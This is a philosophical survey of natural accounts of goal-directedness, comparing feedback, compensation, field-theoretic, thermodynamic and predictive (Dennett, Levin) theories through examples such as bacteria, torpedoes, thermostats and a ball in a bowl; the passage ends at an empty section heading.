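# Whether anything other than a living organism can have goals of its own

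## What it means to give a natural account of goals

A system is goal-directed when it tends to reach or keep a certain state by doing what the circumstances require, as an animal does when it looks for food. Biologists describe tissue repair and the movements of white blood cells in the same way, and engineers speak similarly of thermostats and guided missiles. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how to interpret these descriptions. A natural account of goals explains them by facts that the natural sciences accept, without presupposing a mind, a designer or a purpose. Some accounts apply to a system made of any material, provided that it has the right behaviour, history or organisation. Others tie goals to features of living bodies, such as metabolism and the constant rebuilding of worn-out parts, and on those accounts it is doubtful whether anything but an organism could have a goal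 of its own.

Three cases show the difficulty. A bacterium in water with more sugar on one side swims in short straight runs and turns at random between them. Its runs get longer while the sugar concentration is rising, so on balance it drifts towards the sugar. A homing torpedo steers by signals from a ship and turns when the ship turns. A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls down, rocks back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom.

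The ball, the torpedo and the bacterium all arrive at a predictable place from many starting points, and a push will not usually stop them getting there. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the ball has a goal. The torpedo seems to have one, though the goal is arguably the navy's. No one deploys the bacterium, so if it has a goal at all, the goal is presumably its own, and it isn't obvious what that could mean for a single cell without a brain.

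### Goals, functions and norms

"Teleology" comes from *telos*, the Greek word for an end or goal. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the term in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. *Teleonomy* (Dresow and Love, 2023) distinguishes two current uses of the term. It can refer to a form of explanation, such as explaining a bacterium's turn by the sugar it leads to, or to the phenomenon being explained, such as the directedness of the bacterium's swimming. A biologist can accept that the swimming is directed without using this form of explanation.

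Philosophers usually recognise goal-directed behaviour by its persistence and plasticity. A persistent system returns to a path towards an end after being pushed off it, and a plastic one reaches the same end from different starting points. Biologists also use "plasticity" in a different sense, for one genotype's capacity to produce several forms.

A function is what a part or trait is for, as pumping blood is what a heart is for. Functions and goals both relate means to ends, and it is easy to slide from one to the other, but they belong to different sorts of thing. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of a chair, which has a function and no goal, because a chair does not do anything. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes the same point with a stag's antlers: one can ask what they are for, but not what they are trying to achieve. Only behaviour, or a process that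 unfolds over time, is a candidate for having a goal. (By extension the system that behaves has the goal too: the swallow's goal in flying south is to reach a warmer place.)

Behaviour can have a function as well as a goal, and the two may differ. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial lights show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that is their goal. Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but keeps the conclusion that the state a behaviour aims at need not be the benefit it brings. Even a good theory of functions is therefore not automatically a theory of goals.

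Goals also bring norms, which are standards by which an activity can succeed or fail. Given that the bacterium's goal is sugar, a run towards the sugar is right and a run the other way is a mistake. The ball cannot make such a mistake, so nothing has gone wrong if a dent stops it halfway down the bowl.

The remaining distinction is between intrinsic and extrinsic goals. An intrinsic goal is one that a system has because of what it is or does, and an extrinsic goal is one that it has only because someone outside it assigned it. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, classes the goals of guided missiles and thermostats as extrinsic, since they derive from the devices' design, and reserves the word "agent" for systems that fix their own goals. Older texts can use "intrinsic" differently. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early paper of cybernetics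 (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because its own mechanism corrects its course, whereas nothing in the working of a gun tends towards a target, even if the gunner has a purpose. Their test was where the correction happens rather than where the goal comes from, so the torpedo can be intrinsic by their test and extrinsic by Fulda's without contradiction. From here on, "intrinsic" has the later sense.

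### Aristotle, Kant and "teleonomy"

The contrast between the two sources of goals goes back to Plato and Aristotle. Plato described the natural world as the work of a craftsman who imposed order on it from outside, so historians call his teleology extrinsic. Aristotle did not appeal to a craftsman. He thought that an animal has the parts it has because of its needs and way of life, so the end they serve lies in the animal itself. Moss and Nicholson (2011) stress that this made purposiveness a natural phenomenon for Aristotle, and they ask whether modern attempts to fit norms into nature fail because they start by treating norms as distinctively human.

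In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant held that people cannot help understanding living things as purposive, but that this purposiveness is a product of the limits of human understanding. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* discusses his further view that organisms differ from artefacts in being both organised and self-organising. Later writers have tried to keep that description of organisms while treating their purposiveness as real.

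"Teleonomy" is a much newer word. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced it in 1958 so that his colleagues could describe an organism as end-directed without committing themselves to the view that ends help to produce the things that lead to them. He mistakenly attributed that view to Aristotle, as Dresow and Love point out. The new word was useful to biologists who wanted to distance themselves from vitalism, the doctrine that living things contain a special force, but they did not agree on what it meant. Ernst Mayr called a process teleonomic if a program guided it. George Williams used the noun for the study of what traits are for. Jacques Monod used it for the basic project of every living thing, which he identified with passing on the information characteristic of its species.

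Writers still disagree about what "teleonomy" means. Corning, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution 'On Purpose'*, use it to mean a real internal purposiveness, while *Foundational issues of network models in biology* applies it to phenomena that are only apparently end-directed. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) raise a more serious objection than ambiguity. They argue that natural selection replaces the designer and so accounts for extrinsic purposiveness, but that writers in the "teleonomic" tradition never noticed that intrinsic purposiveness was a separate problem. Dresow and Love would abandon the word. If it is useful at all, it is in the thin sense of goal-directedness without foresight or a designer, which leaves open whether the goals are real or apparent.

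### What an account has to deliver

Fulda sets two requirements for a naturalistic account of goals. The first, causal location, is that the account should place goals in the causal order. Things with goals move other things, so whatever gives them goals has to be part of the physical world, and the account should be able to specify it without using the word "goal" or a synonym. Saying that a bacterium swims towards sugar because it has agency does not meet this requirement.

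A natural account of goals does not require backward causation. A common worry is that it does, because a goal lies in the future and causes come before their effects. Tugby replies in *Teleology* that a knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case there is no future cutting to act as a cause, so the explanation must rest on some present fact about the knife. The same is true of the bacterium that dies before it reaches the sugar. This argument leaves open what the present fact is.

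Fulda's other requirement is explanatory indispensability, a reason why explanations by goals cannot be dropped once the causes are known. The argument turns on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that a system *S* does *φ* in order to achieve *ψ* in circumstances *C*. Then, other things being equal:

- if achieving *ψ* had required *φ\** instead of *φ*, *S* would have done *φ\**;
- if *S* had had a different goal *ψ\**, it would have done what *ψ\** required.

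A cheetah that turned left to follow a gazelle would have turned right if the gazelle had. Experimenters can test such claims by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same and observing whether the behaviour changes to suit. Fulda, following Aristotle, calls the link between means and end hypothetical necessity, meaning that the turn is necessary on the hypothesis that catching the gazelle is the goal.

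A full description of the cheetah's nerves and muscles would presumably yield the same predictions as the explanation by goals, one case at a time. Fulda's best evidence that it would still leave something out is that an amoeba hunting smaller single-celled organisms shows the same pattern without nerves or muscles. Unlike a description of either mechanism, the explanation by goals covers both hunts.

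This requirement is more contentious than causal location. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher and theoretical biologist James DiFrisco calls talk of organisms' decisions shorthand for the operation of a mechanism. He and Richard Gawne have argued that biological agency is a concept without a research programme, because explanations that cite an organism's agency resist further analysis. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who defends agency, agrees that it must be naturalised before it can be useful to science. The requirement is also in tension with causal location, because the more completely an account states the physical conditions for having a goal, the less the goal itself seems to explain. A critic like DiFrisco can accept causal location and see no loss in giving up goal explanations.

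An account must also allow for a system that fails to reach its goal. A salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, but sometimes the stream has dried up. Okasha uses this case against attempts to define a goal by feedback alone, since there is no stream to send the salmon signals. Rosenblueth and his colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings in wider and wider arcs until it misses. This counts as a miss only if the light was the goal, so the account must identify the goal by something other than where the system ends up. Theories of function face a similar demand. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised 2026) lists among the usual aims of such a theory that it should distinguish malfunction from having no function, and real functions from lucky uses, such as a nose holding up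 glasses.

Lastly, an account of goals has to exclude some systems, and opinions differ on which ones. Tugby thinks that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed systems. The biologist Daniel McShea and his colleagues hold that a system is goal-directed when a larger field around it directs its activity, and critics have called that account too permissive. But that criticism can be judged only against cases that the parties already agree on. One of the few is the ball in the bowl, which most theorists want to exclude. They have no such agreement about the torpedo, and an account that excluded it by stipulation would assume an answer to whether a machine can have goals.

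### Are goals real, and do they need life or a mind?

Much of the argument about goals in nature mixes three separate questions. One is whether goals are real or whether people only read them into things. Okasha takes the second possibility seriously. Psychologists have found that from an early age, humans see purpose where there is none. The processes that theorists call goal-directed also vary widely, and knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. These processes may have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone aiming at something. Okasha concludes that the claim that goals are real can be defended only if goal-directed processes share something in their internal workings. The candidate he finds most promising is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal.

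The *Quanta* essay limits goals to living things. It attributes them to organisms but not to hurricanes, although both are organised states with matter and energy flowing through them. A reader could agree that an organism's goals are real and still want to know why only living things can have goals.

Accounts also differ on how agency relates to the mind. Fulda assumes that biological agency requires no consciousness, rationality or intention. DiFrisco thinks the word "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about beliefs and intentions. He accepts that natural selection has made organisms goal-directed, but regards the claim that they devise their own goals as untestable except in creatures that can report on their mental states.

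Whether goals require a mind and whether they require life are separate questions. Rosenblueth and colleagues attributed a purpose to a torpedo without requiring either. Gambarotto and Mossio look for intrinsic purposes in the organisation of living things, including bacteria. The view that goals require a mind leaves open whether a mind requires a living body. Separating these questions exposes the assumptions behind some bad arguments. "The bacterium has no mind, so its goal is only apparent" assumes that real goals require a mind, and "the thermostat is not alive, so its goal is not real" assumes that they require life. *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?* (2023) identifies a further confusion, between whether organisms' goals improve biological explanations and how naturalised goals would change our picture of nature and ourselves. Evidence that bears on the first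 question may not bear on the second.

### Two senses of "general"

An account of goals can be general in its definition, meaning that the definition names no material and anything that meets its conditions counts as having goals. It can also be general in its application, meaning that systems made of different materials actually meet those conditions. Readers can check the definition by reading the account carefully, but whether the application is general depends on which systems exist, and that may change when somebody builds something new.

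The 1943 definition is general both in its wording and in what meets it, since it requires only behaviour controlled by negative feedback, which both torpedoes and animals show. Mayr's definition sounds more biological, and the programs he had in mind were chiefly genetic. But he required a program only to be something material that exists before the process it guides, and he allowed that a computer with suitable instructions may act purposefully. Another account, on which a system has goals only if its parts continually produce and maintain one another, is also general in its wording, since it does not mention carbon or cells. However, its standard example is a living cell, and the definition cannot settle whether anything else qualifies, which is a question for chemists and engineers.

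## Goals as patterns of behaviour

Goals can be defined by behaviour alone, regardless of a thing's material or origin. On this definition, a torpedo and a bacterium both have goals because their behaviour shares a certain pattern. The difficulty is describing that pattern in a way that excludes a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

### Negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow arrived at their 1943 definition by classifying behaviour, by which they meant any change in an object detectable from outside. They set aside passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone, in which the object does not supply the energy. Active behaviour was purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They called purposeful behaviour teleological if it was controlled by negative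 feedback, in which a system responds to the gap between its present state and its goal by acting to narrow it. They classified a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but without feedback, because the strike is over before the snake could correct it.

A thermostat shows the effect of feedback in numbers. Suppose that a heater gives out heat at a rate of 9 × (20 − T), where T is the temperature of the room, so that it works harder the further the room is below 20 degrees. (Most household thermostats simply switch the heater on and off, but a graded response is easier to follow.) The room loses heat at a rate of 1 × (T − O), where O is the temperature outside. The temperature settles where the two rates are equal:

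9 × (20 − T) = T − O, which gives T = (180 + O) / 10.

When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18, with 18 units of heat coming in and 18 going out. When the temperature outside drops to −10, the room settles at 17, with 27 units each way. A heater with a fixed output of 18 units would also keep the room at 18 in the milder weather, but without feedback the room would fall to 8 in the colder weather, a drop of 10 degrees instead of 1.

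The room does not reach 20 degrees in either case. This heater runs only while the temperature is below 20, so some gap has to remain for as long as the room is losing heat. An observer who records only the room's temperature sees it stay near 18. To find the 20 that we would naturally call the goal, the observer has to study how the heater's output depends on the temperature, or ask the person who set the dial. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetics, like behaviourism and evolutionary biology, took artefacts as its model of purpose. That matters because an artefact, unlike a bacterium, usually has someone who can be asked about its goal, as the thermostat does.

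### Compensation

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), replaced the feedback loop with a relation between events that he called directive correlation. It involves an earlier condition C, a circumstance E and a response R that occur together somewhat later, and an outcome G that follows them. The response is directively correlated with the circumstance, with respect to G, if:

- a change in C, within some range, would change both E and R;
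- the values of E and R that result from C always form matched pairs, and only matched pairs lead to G.

The coat of the snowshoe hare fits this definition. The time of year (C) affects both whether there is snow on the ground (E) and whether the hare's coat is white or brown (R). A white coat on snow and a brown coat on bare earth both make the hare hard to see (G), and the other two combinations do not. The hare moults in response to the length of the day, so there is no feedback from the snow. Directive correlation is therefore wider than negative feedback. It also covers the thermostat, with the weather as C, the room's loss of heat as E, the heater's output as R and a temperature between 17 and 18 degrees as G. It excludes the heater with a fixed output because that heater's response never changes.

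The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed a similar idea into a formal scheme, to which he returned in *Teleology Revisited* (1979). Suppose that whether a system is in state G depends on two variables, A and B. (There can be more.) The system is goal-directed with respect to G if:

- a change in A would take the system out of G if B stayed the same;
- when A changes within a certain range, B changes in a way that keeps the system in G or brings it back;
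- A and B are independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone would allow any value of one to occur together with any value of the other.

McShea and Babcock (2024) write in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* that Nagel's favourite example was an engine with a governor, a device that offsets variations in the engine's speed.

The range matters because, outside it, a goal-directed system behaves just like the heater with a fixed output. If the heater in the example can give out at most 27 units, it can compensate for cold weather only down to −10 degrees. Below that, the room cools by one degree for every further degree the outside temperature drops, so when it is −20 outside, the room settles at 7.

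Versions of this scheme are still in use. *What does it mean to be an agent?* describes goal-directed processes as ones that maintain a stable end state through compensating changes in partly separate modules. The ideas of persistence and plasticity also come from this literature, and Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, credit both to Sommerhoff and Nagel.

### Goals that are missing or never reached

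In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the feedback account on the grounds that people and animals often pursue things that do not exist. Israel Scheffler made the same objection in 1959. Like the salmon whose stream has dried up, a cat waiting at a hole with no mouse in it gets no signals from its goal, and even if there is a mouse, it may never come out.

Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions work better for cases of failure, because they concern what would happen over a range of circumstances. A torpedo that runs out of fuel a hundred metres short of a ship was still homing on it, since it would have turned if the ship had turned. Similarly, the cat at the empty hole would have pounced if a mouse had come out. But it would also have pounced on a vole or a ball of wool. Although these conditionals are all true, they do not settle whether the cat was waiting for a mouse, for food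 or for anything small that moves.

Machines raise the same problem. Suppose a torpedo follows a decoy that makes the sound of a ship. It has either failed to reach a ship or succeeded in reaching a source of sound, and its path through the water is the same under either description. A pattern of behaviour doesn't seem enough to settle whether the torpedo has made a mistake. Okasha suggests that goal-directed systems contain an inner state representing the goal. That would help, but anyone who adopts this suggestion is no longer defining goals by behaviour.

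### The ball in the bowl

The definitions may also include too much. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room's temperature T changes at a rate of 10 × (18 − T) with the heater on and 1 × (0 − T) with the heater off, in units where one unit of heat warms the room by one degree. The two formulas have the same form. The unheated room approaches 0 degrees from any starting temperature and returns to 0 after any disturbance, so it is also persistent and plastic, only slower. A cup of tea cools to the temperature of the kitchen in the same way, and a ball in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom.

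The 1943 classification excludes the ball because rolling downhill is passive. But it also excludes the soaring flight of a bird, which Rosenblueth and his colleagues counted as passive because the energy comes from the moving air. A bird soaring in search of food is a clear case of goal-directed behaviour.

Nagel relied on the independence condition. The force that pushes the ball back depends on where the ball is. Given the shape of the bowl and the law of gravity, the ball cannot be halfway up the side without that force. But the laws of nature allow a cold room to contain a heater that is off. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, explains the condition in terms of parts. A torpedo has jets that can act separately, while a ball has no such parts. As expected, the condition also excludes the unheated room, whose loss of heat follows from its temperature by the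 law of cooling. It also excludes the room with the fixed heater, which returns to 18 degrees after someone opens a door but has nothing that could compensate for a change in the weather.

Nagel himself noticed a difficulty. He wrote that a pendulum is not goal-directed relative to Newton's mechanics, but that before Newton it "might very well have counted as goal-directed". To show what is odd about this, Babcock imagines that someone discovers a new law of nature that predicts microbes' search for food almost perfectly. The microbes would be as persistent and plastic as before, and it would be strange if the discovery had taken away their goals. Following McShea, he concludes that knowing the law makes behaviour less mysterious but no less goal-directed.

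Nagel could answer that independence depends on what the laws are, whether or not anyone knows them. I don't think this saves the condition as it stands. While the thermostat is working, the heater's output is 9 × (20 − T), so the temperature fixes the output as strictly as the ball's position fixes the force on it. The two are independent only in the sense that somebody could cut the wire. But somebody could also flatten the bowl, and then there would be no sideways force on a ball in the same position. Nagel needs a reason to treat the wiring as changeable and the shape of the bowl as fixed. The cases do differ in that the thermostat corrects the temperature through a part that can stick or break, while the ball is returned by gravity, which can't break. This may be why people speak of a faulty thermostat and never of a faulty ball, but it doesn't show that the temperature is the thermostat's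 own goal.

Mayr instead distinguished teleonomic processes, which a program guides, from teleomatic ones, which reach an end simply by following the laws of nature, like a rock falling into a well. A computer running a program obeys physics as strictly as the rock does, so the distinction depends on what counts as a program. If a program is any material thing that exists before a process and guides it to an end, then a bowl is a program for the ball that rolls to the bottom of it. Mayr required a program to consist of coded or prearranged information, which is meant to exclude the bowl. But then his distinction is only as clear as the difference between carrying information about an end and having a shape that happens to lead to it. According to Babcock, the distinction has largely fallen out of use, although biologists have kept the word "teleonomy".

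### Field theory

McShea introduced his field theory in 2012 and has since developed it with Gunnar Babcock. They accept that the ball is goal-directed. They treat persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition, and try to explain them by proposing that a larger structure, which McShea calls a field, surrounds the system and guides it.

For the bacterium, the field is the sugar gradient. Only the gradient, and nothing in the cell's machinery, specifies where the sugar is. Because the gradient extends through the water, it can guide the bacterium from many starting points within it and correct its course after a tumble in the wrong direction. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, compare this with a bacterium outside any gradient, which swims and tumbles as before without heading anywhere in particular.

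Fields in this sense include the fields of physics, but any physical structure that is larger than an object and encloses it can also be one, even the wall of a balloon around the gas inside. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives the example of dung beetles, which use the Milky Way to keep a straight course as they roll their dung away from competitors. The beetles lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that hid the sky. The mosquito population of the Alaskan Arctic is a less obvious field. Caribou herds move through it towards places where the insects are less dense, much as a cell moves along a chemical gradient. A collision between two billiard balls involves no field, because the balls are of similar size and neither encloses the other.

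Field theory also challenges Mayr's idea that genes contain a program for growth. Babcock and McShea argue that genes, shut inside single cells, contain no map of the whole body and so cannot direct a cell to its place. In their view, chemical and electrical patterns across the embryo guide the cells, and the genes supply the substances that form those patterns. Their best evidence comes from the biologist Michael Levin's work on flatworms. When experimenters cut off a worm's head and tail and alter the electrical state of what remains, the worm grows a head at each end. It grows two heads again after further cuts, although its genes have not changed. So two worms with the same genes can restore different forms. This counts against the view that genes alone specify the form, but it does not show that they provide no guidance in ordinary growth.

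The claim that guidance always comes from outside is harder to defend. One of Babcock and McShea's main examples is the young sunflower, which follows the sun by day and stops swinging from east to west under a fixed light in a greenhouse. But outdoors, sunflowers turn back to the east at night, when there is no sunlight to follow, which suggests that an internal clock supplies some of the direction. Babcock and McShea mention the clock but regard it as part of the mechanism.

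They also discuss an imaginary organism that approaches light when young and avoids it when older, because of a genetic switch. They say this organism contains two goal-directed systems, with the light directing its movements and some field inside it probably directing the switch. But the light is the same before and after the switch, and only the organism's response to it changes. The light can therefore explain how the organism finds a lamp, but not why it seeks the lamp at one age and avoids it at another.

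Missing goals are less of a problem for field theory than for feedback accounts, because what guides the behaviour need not be the goal itself. Sea turtles use the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where they hatched, and the field would lead them to the same place even if a storm had washed the beach away. Field theory needs a different explanation for people who search for things that never existed. Babcock and McShea suggest that an intention is itself a field, a large-scale state of the brain that steers passing thoughts back to what the person intends to do, but they acknowledge that neuroscientists know little about the structures involved.

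On this theory, goal-directedness comes in degrees. Babcock's rule of thumb is that a system is more goal-directed the further it can depart from its path and still return. A falling rock has almost no goal-directedness, a ball in a bowl has slightly more, and a bacterium has much more. He extends the scale to other parts of non-living nature, including the evolution of minerals. The ranking is plausible, but it does not obviously follow from the rule of thumb. A ball in a deep, wide bowl always returns to the bottom unless a push sends it over the rim, whereas a bacterium makes progress towards the sugar only on average. Babcock also cites the ball's simplicity and the few principles that explain its motion as reasons for its low rank. In that case the bacterium ranks higher partly because it is complex, and anyone measuring goal-directedness has to decide how much weight to give complexity.

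Babcock and McShea answer the complaint that the theory is too permissive by saying that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive and is useful anyway. They add that a field is not enough for a goal, since most things in the Milky Way do not steer by it. Still, the John Templeton Foundation's *purpose agency and field theory*, which describes their research project, lists what makes a field a directing one among the questions that need more work.

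### Running down and keeping going

García-Valdecasas (2025) makes the complaint more specific in *Living systems are targeted*, arguing that field theory counts too many processes as goal-directed because it ignores the difference between terminal and targeted processes. A terminal process runs down towards equilibrium, the state in which no further change happens spontaneously. A targeted process stays away from equilibrium by using this same tendency to run down.

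*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) drew the distinction between terminal and targeted processes earlier, using everyday examples. Sugar dispersing evenly through tea and frozen food warming to the temperature of the kitchen are terminal processes. Putting on a coat is targeted because it slows the loss of heat. Stirring the tea is also targeted, even though it speeds up a terminal process, because someone has to do work to change what would otherwise have happened.

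The bacterium and its surroundings illustrate both kinds of process. Left alone, the sugar would spread evenly through the water, and so would dead bacteria. Live bacteria use energy to gather where the sugar is, and they get energy from the sugar. Field theory describes both the ball and the bacterium as small things guided by larger fields. García-Valdecasas can distinguish them by what happens when they use no energy of their own, since the ball still reaches the bottom of the bowl but the bacterium just drifts.

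His position does not require a special power inside living things. Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree with the field theorists that every causal disposition results from outside influences, and that attributing goals to an organism's components would explain nothing. They argue that the processes in an organism set the conditions for one another. Each process is subject to influences from outside itself, but the organism as a whole produces some of those influences.

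In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea responded to the 2023 paper. They call a field "external" if it is outside the thing it guides, even if that thing is part of an organism. A gradient across an embryo, for example, is outside each cell but inside the embryo. With this clarified, both sides accept that an organism can produce fields that guide its own parts. The thermodynamic objection remains, because on Babcock and McShea's account, whether a process runs towards or away from equilibrium still does not affect whether it counts as goal-directed.

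Babcock and McShea do distinguish organisms from rocks by their agency, which in their view is greater the more of a system's guiding fields lie inside it. By this measure, a hurricane has some agency because the rotating storm directs its own eye. A bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, even though it will eventually starve outside. Babcock and McShea accept both results, and say that organisms do best with an intermediate amount of agency. But their measure is far from García-Valdecasas's distinction, since the bacterium with more agency is the one failing to stay away from equilibrium.

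Field theorists do not seem to have answered the 2025 article in print. They could accept the distinction and say that it identifies an important group of goal-directed systems, but that systems outside the group can be goal-directed too. García-Valdecasas himself presents the distinction as one that field theory could adopt. The remaining dispute would then be partly about how to use the word "goal".

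It is also unclear whether distance from equilibrium can separate targeted processes from terminal ones, as he wants. When oil is heated from below, regular convection cells form in it and last as long as the heat flows. These dissipative structures stay away from equilibrium, but Deacon and García-Valdecasas class them as terminal, because their form depends on the heat source and the material, and because they use up the temperature difference that keeps them going. The thermostat is a harder case. It burns fuel to keep a room at 18 degrees that would otherwise cool to 0, and it does so by reference to a value inside the device, which seems to be enough for a targeted process. But the warmth benefits the householder rather than the thermostat, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas want the work to benefit the system that performs it. That condition concerns how a system maintains itself, which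 some theorists spell out as closure of constraints, rather than the pattern of its behaviour.

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) treat biological systems as candidates for having goals only if they can maintain their own existence. To test for self-maintenance, they imagine moving the system to a random place in its normal environment. A single-celled organism would usually carry on, but a human gene in a random part of the nucleus would generally fail to replicate. They do not apply the test to machines, but the torpedo and the ball would both fail it, although the feedback account was meant to include the torpedo.

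## Goals as descriptions that predict behaviour

Definitions of goals by patterns of behaviour had trouble excluding the ball in the bowl. Another approach compares ways of predicting what a system will do. Mechanics predicts the ball's path so easily that there is no point in supposing the ball is trying to reach the bottom. Hardly anyone could predict a bacterium's path from its chemistry, but assuming that it is after sugar gives a fair idea of where it will be in ten minutes. On this view, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well, whatever the system is made of.

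### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, one works out what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer intended, so one can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring then without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People playing against a chess computer take the intentional stance when they assume that it will find a good move, since they could not calculate the move from its circuits.

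Dennett extends the intentional stance even to thermostats, as the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* mentions, so he needs a reason not to extend it to everything. He considers a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is. That description would never turn out to be wrong, but he objects that it has no predictive value, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. The same objection applies to the ball.

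Dennett contrasts two views of belief, which apply equally well to goals. For a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have a certain virus. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether they have talent, and the answer depends partly on the interests of the person judging. Dennett draws on both views. He thinks that beliefs are objective rather than merely useful, but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can detect them.

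Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle on Earth but has no idea of beliefs or desires. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to buy some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, but would find the human's success miraculous. It has missed a pattern, because the car would still have arrived with the wine if one road had been closed or one shop had run out. Dennett holds that such patterns exist whether or not anyone uses them.

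The ball's return to the bottom of the bowl is also a real pattern. Dennett can deny that the ball has a goal by adding that the intentional stance must predict better than the alternatives. But then whether something has a goal depends on who is predicting, because a Martian who could predict everything from physics would find the bacterium as easy to calculate as the ball.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that depends less on the predictor's abilities. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of sensory input. No single physiological explanation covers all of these cases without also covering behaviour unrelated to food, so only the goal unites them. Even the Martian could discover this by comparing the mechanisms. The condition excludes the ball and a simple thermostat, in which the same strip of metal bends every time the switch closes.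 The bacterium is a borderline case because its various receptors all feed into one pathway that controls its turns.

### Being an agent and being describable as one

Okasha separates the claim that organisms are agents from the practice of describing them as if they were. The claim is about what organisms do now, so it could be true of one assembled in a laboratory yesterday. Biologists use the as-if description to explain what evolution has produced. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they will die and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This can be a good summary of why the behaviour evolved even if the rat has no such thoughts. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites a more extreme example from Okasha's book, in which a cactus has the goal of surviving and its spines are its strategy. The cactus doesn't do anything with its spines,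 so the goal is plainly a way of speaking.

Okasha argues that such descriptions only work if an organism has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits all contribute to one overall goal. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages normally but climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent pursuing its own survival and reproduction would not understand the climb. The as-if description therefore captures the fact that most organisms' traits generally work together, which is not the same as having goals.

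A description can also predict well and suggest the wrong cause. *Portia* spiders reach their prey by long detours, during which they lose sight of it, and they seem to scan the ground before setting off. Someone who assumed that the spider plans its route would predict its path quite well. But experiments show that it chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines in its field of view. Okasha concludes that explaining the spider's behaviour by beliefs and desires would hinder the study of it. A defender of the predictive view could reply that the planning description stops predicting well once an experimenter rearranges the lines, and that a goal description has to predict behaviour under such interference as well as in normal conditions.

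The psychologist Anthony Dickinson devised a test of this kind for rats that have learnt to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive to the rat and then lets the rat use the lever again. A rat that still presses is acting from habit, while one that stops was pressing to get the food, though the two may have behaved identically until then.

Okasha is sympathetic to Dennett's suggestion that there is no sharp line between real and as-if intentions. He adds that if there is one, experiments cannot reveal it, because behaviour that only seems intentional would by definition pass the same tests.

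### Making experiment the judge

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) argue that a system has a goal if tools built around goals, such as control theory and behavioural science, work well for predicting and controlling it. The test applies to evolved, engineered and hybrid systems, including companies, computer programs and xenobots, which are small moving bodies built from frog cells. The minimum requirements are persistence and plasticity, so a thermostat qualifies but a piece of granite does not. They also list many further capacities, from learning to moral judgement, that place a system higher on the scale. They offer no necessary and sufficient conditions and don't think any are available.

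Levin and Resnik add control to Dennett's emphasis on prediction. To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its parts, but one can train a dog and give a person reasons. They call this range a spectrum of persuadability, and use "goal" where an engineer can leave some of the work to the system. They cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment set off the regrowth of a frog's amputated leg over a year and a half, without anyone having to direct the individual cells. They suggest that the more one gets from a small intervention, the better one has chosen the level at which to describe the system.

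But a large result from a small intervention is not enough for a goal, since a match can burn down a forest. The leg differs from the fire if its growth corrects for damage along the way and stops when the leg is complete. These are the older criteria of persistence and plasticity. One of Levin and Resnik's examples shows striking plasticity. Barium makes the heads of flatworms disintegrate, but the worms change the activity of a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate it. Barium was apparently a new problem for them, so they reached a familiar end in a new way. This supports treating the head as something the tissue works towards, but leaves open how the worms found the right genes and whether anything in them resembles a search.

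Levin and Resnik expect the objection that the cells are just following the laws of chemistry. They reply that human brains follow them too, and that a chemical explanation found afterwards is less useful than a way of thinking that led to the discovery. This is a fair defence of their research programme but a weaker argument that the goals exist, since false ideas can also lead to discoveries. Sadi Carnot, for example, worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly treating heat as an indestructible fluid.

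They also describe detecting agency as both fallible and dependent on the observer. These claims are compatible if only the choice of tools depends on the observer. A scientist with no training in behavioural science may miss a goal that a colleague finds, but whether a given tool works does not depend on either scientist.

### A numerical measure

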